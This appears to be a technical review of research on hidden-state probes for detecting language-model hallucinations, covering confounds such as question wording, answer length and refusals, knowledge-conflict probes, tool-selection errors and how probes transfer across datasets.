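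Larger models also make errors that follow a strong association. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models which of two similar scientists matched a description that fitted both except for one decisive fact. An example of this kind of error is choosing Einstein over Fermi when the description says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and many errors persisted even when the model answered the relevant factual questions correctly on their own. Hu and colleagues did not examine hidden states, so it is unknown whether probes would miss these errors.

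### What the question gives away

The label may also be predictable from the question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes three ways this can happen. A model may be strong in science and weak in history, so the topic predicts the error. A question with two options is easier to guess than an open one. Some reference answers are incomplete. If the data list only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the correct answer "mathematics" counts as a hallucination, and a probe can learn which topics have incomplete reference answers.

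They estimate the model's own contribution by subtraction:

contribution of the model's state = score from hidden states − score from the question alone

They conclude that existing detectors rely heavily on the question. But the subtraction works only if the two sources don't overlap. Suppose a model has learned every fact in physics and none in history, and its hidden states perfectly record which facts it has learned. The topic alone predicts every error, so the difference is zero. The difference can therefore be small even when the hidden states contain the information, because the data set can't distinguish the two explanations.

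Kazei designed ConfabQA, released in November 2026, to make it easier to distinguish probes that read truth from probes that read something correlated with it. Some test sets combine easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data end. The labels "correct" and "before the cutoff" then almost coincide, so a probe that only detects "2025" in the question can appear to detect truth. ConfabQA adds obscure questions from before the cutoff, whose answers were probably in the training data but which the model is likely to get wrong. When asked who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony, for example, Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner.

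The 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema:

| Category | Questions | Answered correctly by Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 143 | 62.2% |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 33.3% |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 19.5% |

Kazei compared the probe, which reads the last prompt token, with four classifiers that never see a hidden state. All are logistic regressions:

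- **Words:** the words and word pairs in the question, with rarer ones weighted more heavily.
- **Surface features:** the question's length, any year it mentions, and counts of digits, commas and capitalised words.
- **Surface features and domain:** the same features plus the subject area, such as cinema.
- **Surface features, domain and category:** the same again plus the category from the table above, which a person assigned according to expected difficulty.

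The last classifier is a demanding comparison, because it knows roughly how hard each question should be. The table shows accuracy in predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B answers correctly:

| Questions | Always guessing the commoner label | Best prompt-only baseline | Probe | Probe's margin over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 points |
| Before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 points |
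| Obscure only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 points |

The probe seems to score 12 to 32 points higher than always guessing the more common label, but it beats the best prompt-only baseline by at most 3 points, which is less than the typical variation between rounds of cross-validation.

Surface features alone gave 83% accuracy on the obscure questions. This is probably because Kazei built the questions from templates, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?". Length and punctuation can identify the template, and some templates are much harder for the model than others. Questions from the same template could also appear in both the training and test data.

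Label errors may have hidden part of the signal. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, and a stricter grader with web search agreed with 87% of Qwen's labels. With the stricter grader's labels, the probe's margin over the word-based classifier rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points.

### The Llama result

Kazei then took questions from PopQA and TriviaQA and drew 30 random subsamples with equal numbers of correct and other answers. The margins over the strongest prompt-only baseline were much larger for Llama than for Qwen:

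| Data set | Model | Average margin | Range over the subsamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Qwen3-1.7B | +4.4 points | 2.1 to 6.5 |
| PopQA | Qwen3-4B | +5.8 points | 2.3 to 11.6 |
| PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B | +24.9 points | 20.6 to 29.0 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-1.7B | +9.6 points | 5.1 to 13.8 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | +21.3 points | 19.5 to 22.9 |

Kazei suggests that training explains the gap. In one stage of training, Meta taught Llama 3 to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, which may have required a clearer internal signal of what it knows. Testing this would require training the same model with and without that stage. Size doesn't explain the gap, because the larger Qwen model has more parameters than Llama 3.2 3B.

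However, the margins over the prompt-only baselines exaggerate the difference between the models. With refusals removed from the PopQA data, Llama's probe was 82.4% accurate and the smaller Qwen's was 79.2%, only about 3 points lower. The baselines differed far more, at 61.6% for Llama and 75.9% for Qwen. Kazei writes that Llama's lower baseline does not explain the gap between the two margins, but it accounts for 14.3 points of that 17.5-point gap. Qwen's probe may be detecting much the same thing as Llama's, on questions whose wording happens to predict Qwen's success.

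Llama's probes also worked on data sets they weren't trained on. Kazei trained probes on each of the three data sets and applied them unchanged to the other two. Llama's average margin over always guessing the more common label fell from 18.9 to 15.2 points, or 81% of the original margin, and its probes beat that guess in five of six cases. The probes for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B did worse on average than that guess. The 81% doesn't apply to the 21 to 25 points in the table, which are margins over the prompt-only baselines.

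### Answer length

Wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that this is because models add detail to keep a false answer coherent and because one error leads to others. When a model judge labeled the answers and the prompt included examples of the expected format, the length of a single answer in tokens detected hallucinations with an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 for Mistral-7B. Perplexity, which measures the model's confidence, scored 0.78 and 0.64, so length worked better for Mistral.

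Some detectors based on hidden states may mainly measure answer length. Scores from the sampling method INSIDE correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. The paper tested no trained probes, but a probe applied to a finished answer could also rely on length.

Answer length can distort an evaluation. In one experiment, researchers duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which changed none of the facts. With ROUGE labels, AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

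Length can be a legitimate cue to hallucination, because a longer text contains more claims that could be wrong. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, a text with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing an error. In one data set used in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained hallucinations, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. A probe that detects length would help decide which of these responses to check, but it couldn't distinguish a true claim from a false one.

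Matching answers by length removes most of the problem. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) sorted answers into length bins and drew hallucinated and sound answers from the same bins. A classifier that used only length then had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53 in all eight combinations of model and data set.

One can also keep all the data and test whether the detector's score still varies with length among answers with the same label. *The First Token Knows* (2026) does this for a confidence score based on the answer's first token. For Llama on PopQA, the correlation between the score and length went from −0.16 to −0.02 after controlling for correctness. On TriviaQA, the correlation only went from −0.23 to −0.18, so the score was still partly related to length.

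### Refusals counted as errors

When refusals count as errors, a probe can score well by detecting that the model is about to refuse, without distinguishing true answers from false ones.

ConfabQA labels refusals separately. Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 questions, all about events after the cutoff. The probe distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers with 89.4% accuracy, 7.4 points above the best prompt-only baseline. The margin rose to 9.6 points when Kazei used only questions from after the cutoff, so the probe wasn't just detecting recent dates. The margin for Gemma 2 2B was 16.3 points. So Qwen's hidden states add much more information about whether it will refuse than about whether it will be right.

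Qwen's refusals almost always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei passed the probe's direction through the part of the model that converts hidden states into words, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", so the probe was largely detecting the first word of a refusal.

Kazei then added this direction to the hidden state at the last prompt token, or subtracted it. Each row below is based on 30 questions, and the dose is relative to the average length of the hidden state:

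| Original answer | Outcome | Dose −1.2 | No change | Dose +0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Begins like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Wrong | Is a refusal | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal | Is a refusal | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Is a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Stays correct | 93% | 100% | 57% |

Adding the direction made nearly all the wrong answers begin like refusals, but most still went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with "As", without changing the hidden state, led to refusals in 37% of cases, about the same as the 30% from adding the direction. The direction therefore seems to control how the answer begins, and the model then continues from that opening as it normally would. Subtracting the direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the model had not been refusing questions it could answer correctly.

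Large doses can turn refusals into wrong answers regardless of direction. At −1.2, one of three random directions also did this to 16 of 30 refusals. The results at −0.3 are better evidence that the direction matters, because the random directions left at least 29 of 30 refusals in place, while the probe's direction left only 12.

Kazei repeated the experiment with the direction that the correctness probe had found in layer 18. At the largest dose, 17% of wrong answers became correct whether Kazei added the direction or subtracted it. A direction that the model used to represent truth should have opposite effects when reversed. But the correctness probe had barely beaten the prompt-only baselines on Qwen, so there may have been little for the intervention to change. Llama would be a better model for this test because the probe beat the baselines by a much larger margin there.

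Refusals account for only part of Llama's margin. When Kazei removed them and retrained the probes, the margin fell from 24.9 to 20.8 points on PopQA and from 21.3 to 17.7 on TriviaQA, leaving about 83% of it.

The transfer result is harder to interpret because its data still included refusals. On ConfabQA, Llama gave 544 responses that weren't correct, and at least 475 of them were refusals. A probe trained on PopQA, where Llama refused 63% of the questions, could do well on ConfabQA mostly by detecting refusals. Repeating the transfer test on only the questions that Llama tried to answer would show how much of the 81% comes from detecting correctness.

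### Facts that another wording can reach

Wrong answers also differ in whether the model could have given the right one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, ask each question again in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, with several instructions and sampling settings. They divide the original errors into three groups:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version of the question gets the right answer.
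- **Confabulation:** no version gets the right answer, and the model never expresses uncertainty. (Kazei uses the same word for any confident wrong answer.)
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version gets the right answer, but the model says at least once that it is unsure. Kim and colleagues don't count these cases as hallucinations.

About ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels. Kim and colleagues classified 62% of the errors that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B made on TriviaQA and SimpleQA as semantic illusions and 36% as confabulations. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. So the models had mostly confabulated on questions where they would admit uncertainty if invited to.

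The truth and recall explanations predict different results on this test. A probe that detects a clash between an answer and a fact the model has stored should do best on semantic illusions, where the model can produce that fact, while a probe that detects that the model has nothing to recall should do best on confabulations. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, four of which estimate uncertainty from internal states. As a group, these four detected confabulations better than semantic illusions, regardless of how many paraphrases were used to determine the labels. This favours the recall explanation, although the group is small and not all four methods are probes like those described here.

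The criterion for a "semantic illusion" is also loose, since a single right answer is enough. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing right each time and its guesses are independent, it has a 40% chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts and a 79% chance in thirty. For half of the semantic illusions, the model answered no more than about one paraphrase in six correctly. Some of them may therefore involve facts the model doesn't know but guessed correctly at least once, which would blur the comparison between the two groups.

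Most methods did worst on the confabulations that remained when the model could say "I don't know". Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 50% of these on average, compared with 36% of semantic illusions. They gave their highest hallucination scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, so an evaluation that counts those answers as hallucinations overstates their performance.

### How strong is the case for truth?

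The best evidence that the probes read truth is Llama's margin of 18 to 21 points after Kazei removed the refusals. Neither simple features of the question nor an upcoming refusal explains that margin. The probe runs before the answer begins, so it can't be measuring the answer's length, though it might be predicting it.

The probes may still be detecting recall rather than truth. The word-based baseline can't identify whether an unfamiliar name belongs to a famous person, but the model's hidden states probably encode this. In Cheang and colleagues' data, popularity alone detected unassociated errors in a related Llama model with an AUROC of 0.87. Kazei sampled the PopQA questions by popularity but did not include popularity in the baselines. The case that Llama's probe reads truth would be much stronger if the probe kept its margin over a baseline that included popularity and also detected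 associated errors, but neither study ran both tests.

Until then, the evidence better supports the view that these probes mostly detect whether the model has recalled something relevant. Such a detector is still useful, because 84% of Llama's errors in Cheang and colleagues' data were unassociated. But a low score doesn't justify trusting an answer about a well-known person.

### Controls for a new study

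A study that claims to have found a truth signal should include at least these controls:

- **Labels:** Check the grader against human labels, and give refusals a separate class.
- **Question:** Report the margin over a prompt-only baseline that includes the subject's popularity, and keep questions from the same template in the same fold. Pairing each question with a true and a false answer, as Aiersilan did, stops the question alone from predicting the label. For the model's own answers, a study could sample several per question and compare the right ones with the wrong ones.
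- **Length:** Match right and wrong answers by length, or report how well length alone predicts the label.
- **Kind of error:** Report associated and unassociated errors separately, and use about ten paraphrases to find out which facts the model can reach.
- **Models:** Test at least two model families with different training, since Qwen alone or Llama alone would have suggested opposite conclusions.

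## Whether conflict and hallucination share an internal signal

Hallucination probes may detect failed recall, or they may detect a clash between two pieces of knowledge. If models gave false answers mainly when their memory conflicted with the prompt, the same internal signal might mark both knowledge conflicts and hallucinations, and one probe could detect both.

The two labels are not equivalent, however. Suppose the passage and the model's memory give opposite answers, and one of them is right. There are four possible outcomes:

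| Passage | Model follows | Example | True? | Faithful to the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Passage | "Otto Preminger" produced *The Cardinal* | Yes | Yes |
| True | Memory | "Martin Ransohoff" produced it | No | No |
| False | Passage | "Japan" hosted the 2016 Olympics | No | Yes |
| False | Memory | "Brazil" hosted them | Yes | No |

A conflict can end in a correct answer, a factual error, an unfaithful answer, or both faults at once. A perfect conflict probe would give all four cases the same score. Errors also occur without conflict, for example when the model answers incorrectly with no passage, or when the passage contains the same mistake the model learned in training.

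Conflict may still make errors more common. If 50 of 100 answers are false when the prompt contains a conflict, and 10 of 100 are false when it doesn't, the conflict prompts account for 50 of the 60 false answers and 50 of the 140 true ones. A probe that detected conflict perfectly would then detect false answers with an AUROC of 0.74, even though its score wouldn't separate the conflicts that lead to false answers from those that lead to true ones. To do better, the probe would need a score that varied with the outcome of the conflict.

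### Swapping the probes

Laraspata and colleagues tested in both directions whether conflict and hallucination share an internal signal. They assume that models learned mostly accurate facts in training, so a hallucinated answer placed in the prompt should clash with the model's memory, and a conflict probe should flag it. Conversely, a hallucination probe should flag a passage that contradicts the model's memory.

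They first rebuilt two earlier detectors, the conflict probe of Zhao and colleagues and the hallucination probe of Snyder and colleagues, and then ran each on the other's task without retraining:

| | Conflict probe | Hallucination probe |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-8B | Falcon-7B |
| Training data | NQ-Swap | TriviaQA |
| Input | Hidden state, attention output or MLP output, at each layer | Attention or MLP activations at each layer, or output logits |
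| Classifier | Logistic regression with an L1 penalty | 256 ReLU units with 50% dropout |
| Optimiser | Adam, step size 0.002, cut by 5% after each epoch | AdamW, step size 0.0001, weight decay 0.01 |
| Training | 20 epochs in batches of 64, repeated 20 times | 1,000 steps in batches of 128 |
| Accuracy on its own task | About 80% | Up to 68% |
| New task | Mu-SHROOM, HaluEval dialogues and HaluBench | NQ-Swap |

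Adam and AdamW are forms of gradient descent that adapt the step size for each weight. Logits are the model's raw scores for each possible next token, before softmax turns them into probabilities.

Of the three hallucination data sets, Mu-SHROOM contributed 2,401 answers in 14 languages, all hallucinated. HaluEval contributed 10,000 hallucinated and 10,000 normal dialogue responses. HaluBench has 7,170 hallucinated and 7,730 sound answers from fields such as finance and medicine, each with a question and a supporting context.

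On these data, the conflict probes' AUROC stayed close to 0.5. Their accuracy fluctuated across layers, reaching about 0.65 at a few. It fell in layers 15 to 25, roughly where the probes had been best at detecting conflicts.

The hallucination probes did no better on NQ-Swap. Accuracy and AUROC hovered around 0.5, with small peaks of about 0.55 at layers 14 and 20. For the logits, Laraspata and colleagues give exact figures:

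| Task for the probe on Falcon-7B's logits | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (TriviaQA) | 0.626 | 0.655 |
| Conflict (NQ-Swap) | 0.519 | 0.517 |

The first row agrees well with the result from Snyder and colleagues, whose classifier on the same model's output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.64 on TriviaQA. The reproduction therefore seems sound, but the probe had only a weak signal to transfer.

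Laraspata and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, conflict does not fully explain the activation patterns of hallucinations. They suggest that hallucinations may arise from more complex or unrelated mechanisms.

### Accuracy of 0.65 from probes that detect nothing

The conflict probes' best accuracies on hallucinations don't point to a shared signal either. Laraspata and colleagues report about 0.65 at layers 4 and 28 for the MLP output and at layers 1 and 6 for the attention output. But in Zhao and colleagues' results, conflict probes at the earliest layers were at chance even on conflicts, so a probe at layer 1 can't be detecting hallucinations by detecting conflicts.

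The mix of labels offers a simpler explanation. A probe that flagged every item as hallucinated would be 100% accurate on Mu-SHROOM, 50% on HaluEval and 48% on HaluBench, for an average of 66%. A probe that flagged nothing would average 34%. Laraspata and colleagues do not state in their text whether the 0.65 is such an average, but a probe could average anywhere from 34% to 66% without being able to tell hallucinated answers from sound ones.

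### What changed besides the task

The conflict probe was trained on prompts that contained a passage and a question, using the model's state just before it answered. The test prompts instead contained a question and an answer written by another model. This answer replaced the passage as the text that might contradict the probed model's memory, and the probed model's own reply was not used.

Such a change can shift all of a probe's scores by the same amount without changing its AUROC. Suppose a probe scores two conflict prompts at 1 and 2 and two prompts without conflicts at −2 and −1, and flags anything above 0. If the new format adds 5 to every score, the probe flags all four prompts and its accuracy drops to 50%. The conflict prompts still rank highest, so the AUROC is still 1. A uniform shift in scores therefore can't explain an AUROC near 0.5.

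A probe trained on one kind of conflict can fail on another because the hidden state encodes them in different directions. Suppose a conflict with a passage raises the first entry of the hidden state, while a conflict with a supplied answer raises the second. A probe with weights (1, 0) detects the first kind perfectly but scores at chance on the second, even though a linear probe with weights (0, 1) would detect the second kind perfectly.

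In the pilot by Lee and two colleagues, a direction fitted to detect hallucination in supplied answers did no better than guessing on the model's own answers, even though only the source of the answers had changed. Laraspata and colleagues changed both the property and the format, so we can't tell from their result which change made the probe fail.

A positive control would have helped separate the two. For example, one could check that Llama-3-8B answers "Brazil" to the Olympics question from memory, then supply "Japan" in one prompt and "Brazil" in another, both in the same format as the hallucination data. If the conflict probe separated many such pairs but stayed at chance on HaluEval, the case for two distinct signals would be much stronger. If it also failed on the pairs, its failure on HaluEval would not be evidence about hallucination.

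Later work suggests that a control on HaluEval was feasible. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained small nonlinear probes on TriviaQA alone and found that they also detected errors on HaluEval. These were correctness probes on other models, so they can't replace the missing control, but they show that a probe trained on another dataset can find a usable signal on HaluEval. Bhandari and colleagues also argue that a single linear direction misses part of the signal that transfers, and Laraspata and colleagues' conflict probe was linear.

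### Did the hallucinated answers conflict with memory?

The test also depends on Llama-3-8B knowing the right answers. If it knows a share k of them, then by the same reasoning as for accuracy on NQ-Swap, a probe that detects every clash with memory has an AUROC of:

0.5 + k/2

Even if the model knew only a fifth of the facts, a perfect probe would score 0.60. Gaps in the model's knowledge therefore can't explain a score near 0.5 unless the model knew almost none of the facts.

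The HaluEval dialogues are a hard test of that knowledge. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took existing dialogues based on supplied knowledge and had ChatGPT write two hallucinated responses to each, then pick the more plausible one. When asked whether a response contained a hallucination, ChatGPT was right 72.4% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was right 44.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

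Laraspata and colleagues write that humans annotated these items, but Li and colleagues describe human labels only for a separate set of 5,000 general queries. ChatGPT wrote and selected the hallucinated dialogue responses. Li and colleagues' instructions for dialogues covered only "extrinsic" hallucinations, which usually means claims that can't be verified from the source. Such claims need not contradict anything the model learned in training.

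HaluBench raises a similar problem. Its items include a context, but the prompt that Laraspata and colleagues describe contains only the question and the answer. If an answer is wrong only according to the context, a model that isn't given the context can't detect the error.

The result may also be due to the probe itself. Conflict probes trained on NQ-Swap probably detect edited passages to some extent, in which case they should fail on prompts that contain none. That failure would not be evidence for or against memory conflicts.

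### The reverse test

The chance-level result for the hallucination probes is easier to interpret. Every NQ-Swap question appears under both labels, so a probe that mostly detects whether a question is hard or its subject obscure will give the question's two prompts similar scores and have an AUROC near 0.5.

This supports part of Laraspata and colleagues' conclusion. The signal Falcon-7B's probe uses to predict wrong trivia answers isn't a general sign of conflict that also appears when a passage contradicts the model's memory. But the probe was trained only on closed-book questions, and nobody checked whether it could still predict errors when the prompt contained a passage.

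A better test would also have used Falcon-7B's own answers on NQ-Swap, because the conflict label records which passage was in the prompt, not whether the model answered wrongly. If the model answers "Brazil" when given the false Olympics passage, it is correct, but the test still counts a low hallucination score for that prompt as a miss.

### Fourteen languages, one label

Laraspata and colleagues also ran the conflict probes separately on each of Mu-SHROOM's languages, which include Basque and Mandarin Chinese. Accuracy was similar across languages, especially for the attention and MLP outputs. They take this as evidence that probing is robust in multilingual settings.

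The data can't support that claim, because accuracy on Mu-SHROOM is the share of answers that the probe flags. A probe that flagged 60% of the answers at random would be about 60% accurate in every language. With an average of 172 answers per language, its accuracies would typically differ from 60% by about four points, so the curves would lie close together. On the data sets that had both labels, these probes could barely tell the two kinds of answer apart.

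Some of the text in Mu-SHROOM is free of hallucination, but no whole answer is. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vazquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) set it up as a shared task in which systems had to find the hallucinated spans. According to one entry, *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a span gets a "soft" label if at least one annotator marked it and a "hard" label if more than half did. Laraspata and colleagues replaced these with one label per answer, so an answer with one invented date counts the same as one that is entirely false.

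Tokens that no annotator marked in the original span annotations could serve as the missing negatives. Researchers could score every token and compare these with the tokens inside the hard-labeled spans, which would give an AUROC for each language. The probe would need retraining, because it was trained only on the last token of a prompt. Some languages might also have too little data, because the validation set covers only 10 of the 14 (*NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025).

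### Conflicts over tools

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (December 2026), Qi, Tang and colleagues found a close link between conflict and a different kind of hallucination. Language models working as agents call external tools, such as a weather service, by writing the tool's name and its arguments, and the prompt lists the available tools. The paper counts it as a tool-selection hallucination if the model calls a tool that isn't on the list or picks the wrong one.

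The conflict here is between the list and the model's habits. To measure a habit, Qi and colleagues removed the list, sampled ten calls for each query and recorded how often the most common tool name appeared. If a model wrote "fetch_weather_info" in seven of ten samples, the strength of its habit was 0.7. The average strength ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 across the six models.

They then gave the model a list on which the right tool had either its preferred name or an unfamiliar name and a reworded description. For a weather query, "geo_obs_historical" might replace "fetch_weather_info". The new tool did the same job, so a correct call was always possible.

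With the preferred name, Llama-3.1-8B chose wrongly about 5% of the time, however strong its habit was. With the unfamiliar name, its error rate rose from 18.3% in the fifth of queries where its habit was weakest to 79.0% in the fifth where it was strongest.

Next, they probed the hidden state at the last token of the input, in these steps:

1. They took 1,200 queries from three tool-use data sets and built versions with and without a conflict.
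2. They set aside 240 queries for testing and kept all versions of a query on the same side of the split.
3. They fitted a logistic regression at every layer to distinguish conflicts from matching cases, and chose the layer and penalty on validation data.
4. They ranked the conflict prompts by the probe's score and measured how often the model made errors in each fifth.

The fourth step is the important one for hallucination. All its prompts contain a conflict, so the probe can't succeed just because errors are more common in prompts with conflicts. The probe was also trained without error labels.

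| Model | Conflict accuracy | Errors in the lowest-scoring fifth | Errors in the highest-scoring fifth | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, tool selection | 87.2% | 19.6% | 81.2% | 0.84 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, tool selection | 85.6% | 17.8% | 79.4% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, argument names | 79.4% | 8.4% | 35.6% | 0.75 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, argument names | 76.8% | 7.2% | 33.8% | 0.74 |

The last two rows come from a similar experiment that renamed the tool's arguments but not the tool itself. Four more models, with up to 70 billion parameters, gave similar results. Their AUROCs for tool selection ranged from 0.80 to 0.88.

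### How well the controls hold up

Shuffling the conflict labels reduced the tool-selection probes' accuracy to 50–51%. When Qi and colleagues removed the tool list, leaving only the query, accuracy was about 53%, roughly the same as always guessing the more common label. The probes therefore couldn't detect the conflict from the query alone.

Neither control rules out the possibility that the probe only detects strange tool names. To test this, Qi and colleagues gave tools new names that still fitted the model's habit, such as "retrieve_weather_data" for "fetch_weather_info". These paraphrases differed from the preferred names by about as many characters as the conflicting names did. Llama's average conflict score was 0.24 for the preferred names, 0.41 for the paraphrases and 0.81 for the conflicting names, so novelty accounts for some of the signal but not most of it.

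The paraphrases are also clearer than the conflicting names. "retrieve_weather_data" suits a question about the weather, while "geo_obs_historical" is hard to interpret. A probe that detected a poor match between the query and the tool names would pass this control, and obscure names could cause errors even in a model with no habits. The effect of habit strength is harder to explain this way, because error rates differed by 60 points between weak and strong habits even though all the conflict prompts had unfamiliar names.

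Qi and colleagues acknowledge that fully ruling out such shifts in the input would require changing the strength of a habit while keeping the tool list fixed. One of their experiments comes close. It uses LinSteer, a published method that adds a vector to the model's activations to improve tool selection. Qi and colleagues split this vector into a part that points towards strong habits and a remainder. The first part alone strengthened Llama's habits by 0.06 and raised its average error rate over six versions of the tool lists by 0.9 points. The remainder barely changed the habits and lowered the error rate by 0.5 points.

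This is causal evidence that stronger habits lead to more errors, though the effects are small. Qi and colleagues do not report whether the conflict probe's score also changed, so the result cannot be tied to what the probe measures.

### EscapeGuard

LinSteer and four other methods for reducing tool errors reduced tool-selection errors when the tools had their standard names but increased them when the right tool had a new name, and none lowered the average over all six versions. Qi and colleagues call this hallucination escape and attribute it to the way the methods strengthen the models' habits.

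Their alternative, EscapeGuard, uses the conflict probe as a switch. If its score P exceeds a threshold τ of 0.6, the system increases the model's attention to the tool names and descriptions. It adds the following amount to the attention score of each of those tokens, before softmax:

λ(P − τ)/(1 − τ), with λ = 1.8

If P is 0.9, the addition is 1.8 × 0.75 = 1.35. This multiplies the token's weight by e^1.35, or about 3.9, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. When the model then writes the arguments, a second probe controls the same kind of boost for the chosen tool's argument list.

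EscapeGuard cut Llama-3.1-8B's tool-selection errors from 50.4% to 8.6% with new tool names, and from 22.7% to 7.5% with standard names. It adds 4% to 6% to the running time. These results suggest that many of the errors come from too little attention to the list. EscapeGuard changes attention but doesn't change the probe's direction, so the results don't show that the model itself uses the conflict signal.

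The underlying behaviour isn't limited to small models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the wrong tool for 3.9% of queries with standard names and 19.6% with new ones. The model is closed, so nobody outside OpenAI can probe it for the internal signal.

### Why both results can hold

In the tool experiments, the list in the prompt is always right, so only the first two rows of the four-case table can occur. Following memory instead of the prompt is therefore always an error, and any signal that predicts which source the model will follow also predicts hallucination.

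With ordinary passages, the link depends on how often the passage is right. Let t be the share of conflicts in which the passage is true and the memory false, with the reverse in the rest. If the model's choice of source doesn't depend on which one is right, and third answers are left out, then:

P(false answer | model follows memory) = t

P(false answer | model follows passage) = 1 − t

For the tool lists, t is 1. For NQ-Swap questions that the model can answer from memory, t is 0, so following memory gives the right answer. If a score predicted errors in the tool experiments by predicting that the model would follow its memory, it should therefore predict correct answers on NQ-Swap. If t is one half, the source has no relation to truth.

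Brink and colleagues knew which source held the answer, so the link they found between using the wrong source and making errors fits this account.

Laraspata and colleagues' conflict probe faced neither situation. The hallucinations came from other models, so Llama-3-8B had no choice of source for the probe to predict. The format also changed, whereas Qi and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same kind of prompt:

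| | Laraspata and colleagues, conflict probe | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text that may clash with the model | An answer by another model | A list of tools |
| Who makes the error | Another model | The probed model |
| Prompt format in training and testing | Different | The same |
| Source that is right | Unknown for each item | Always the list |
| AUROC for hallucination | About 0.5 | 0.81 to 0.84 for tool selection |

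### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would use one model, one prompt format and the model's own answers, and would include both true and false passages:

1. Ask each question closed-book several times, in different wordings, and keep those to which the model gives a stable answer, right or wrong.
2. Have a single language model write two passages for each question, one that supports the remembered answer and one that contradicts it. When the memory is wrong, the contradicting passage gives the true answer.
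3. Let the model answer with each passage, and record whether the answer is true and which source it matches. Keep third answers as a separate class.
4. Fit a conflict probe and an error probe at the last prompt token, using the same layers and separate questions for training and testing.
5. Check that each probe works on its own label, then apply it to the other one. For comparison, report the score of a probe trained directly on that other label.

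The most informative figure would be how well the conflict score predicts false answers among the conflict prompts alone, calculated separately for true and false passages:

| What the conflict score reflects | AUROC with true passages | AUROC with false passages |
|---|---|---|
| A general sign of error | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Memory winning over the passage | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| The passage winning over memory | Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
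| The presence of a conflict, but not its outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first row would mean that conflict and hallucination share a signal. The last would support Laraspata and colleagues, provided each probe worked on its own labels. Qi and colleagues' results are compatible with either of the first two rows, because all their prompts are "true passage" prompts.

The experiment needn't be large. With 270 true and 270 false answers for each kind of passage, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.025. Llama-3-8B gave the remembered answer to 27% of the conflict prompts in NQ-Swap, so about 1,000 questions with false passages should yield 270 such answers. Small models also answer many questions wrongly from memory, and these questions can be paired with true passages.

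If the conflict score did predict errors, a further test would be to delete the probe's direction from the activations while the model answers and compare the effect with that of deleting random directions. If the direction carries a shared signal that the model uses, deleting it should change the error rate for both true and false passages. If it only influences which source the model follows, deleting it should raise the error rate for one kind of passage and lower it for the other.

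## How trained probes perform on other datasets and tasks

When Laraspata and colleagues tried a conflict probe on hallucinations, it scored at chance, but they had changed both the property to detect and the prompt format. A milder test keeps the model and the label (whether an answer is true or supported) and changes only the data. Published results for this test range from near-perfect to worse than chance.

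### Direction shift and threshold shift

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries. In task A, it averages (1, 0) for true answers and (−1, 0) for false ones. In task B, the averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each entry has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Training data | Learned weights, up to scale | AUROC on task A | AUROC on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.50 |
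| Task B | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 0.84 | 0.84 |

As with the two kinds of conflict in the previous section, the probe trained on task A does not use the entry that matters in task B. The probe trained on both tasks works on each, but less well than one trained on that task alone, because it always includes noise from the entry that is useless for that task.

Transfer can also be worse than chance. In a task C where true answers average (−1, 0) and false ones (1, 0), the probe trained on A has an AUROC of 0.08. Its direction still separates true answers from false ones, but the false ones usually score higher.

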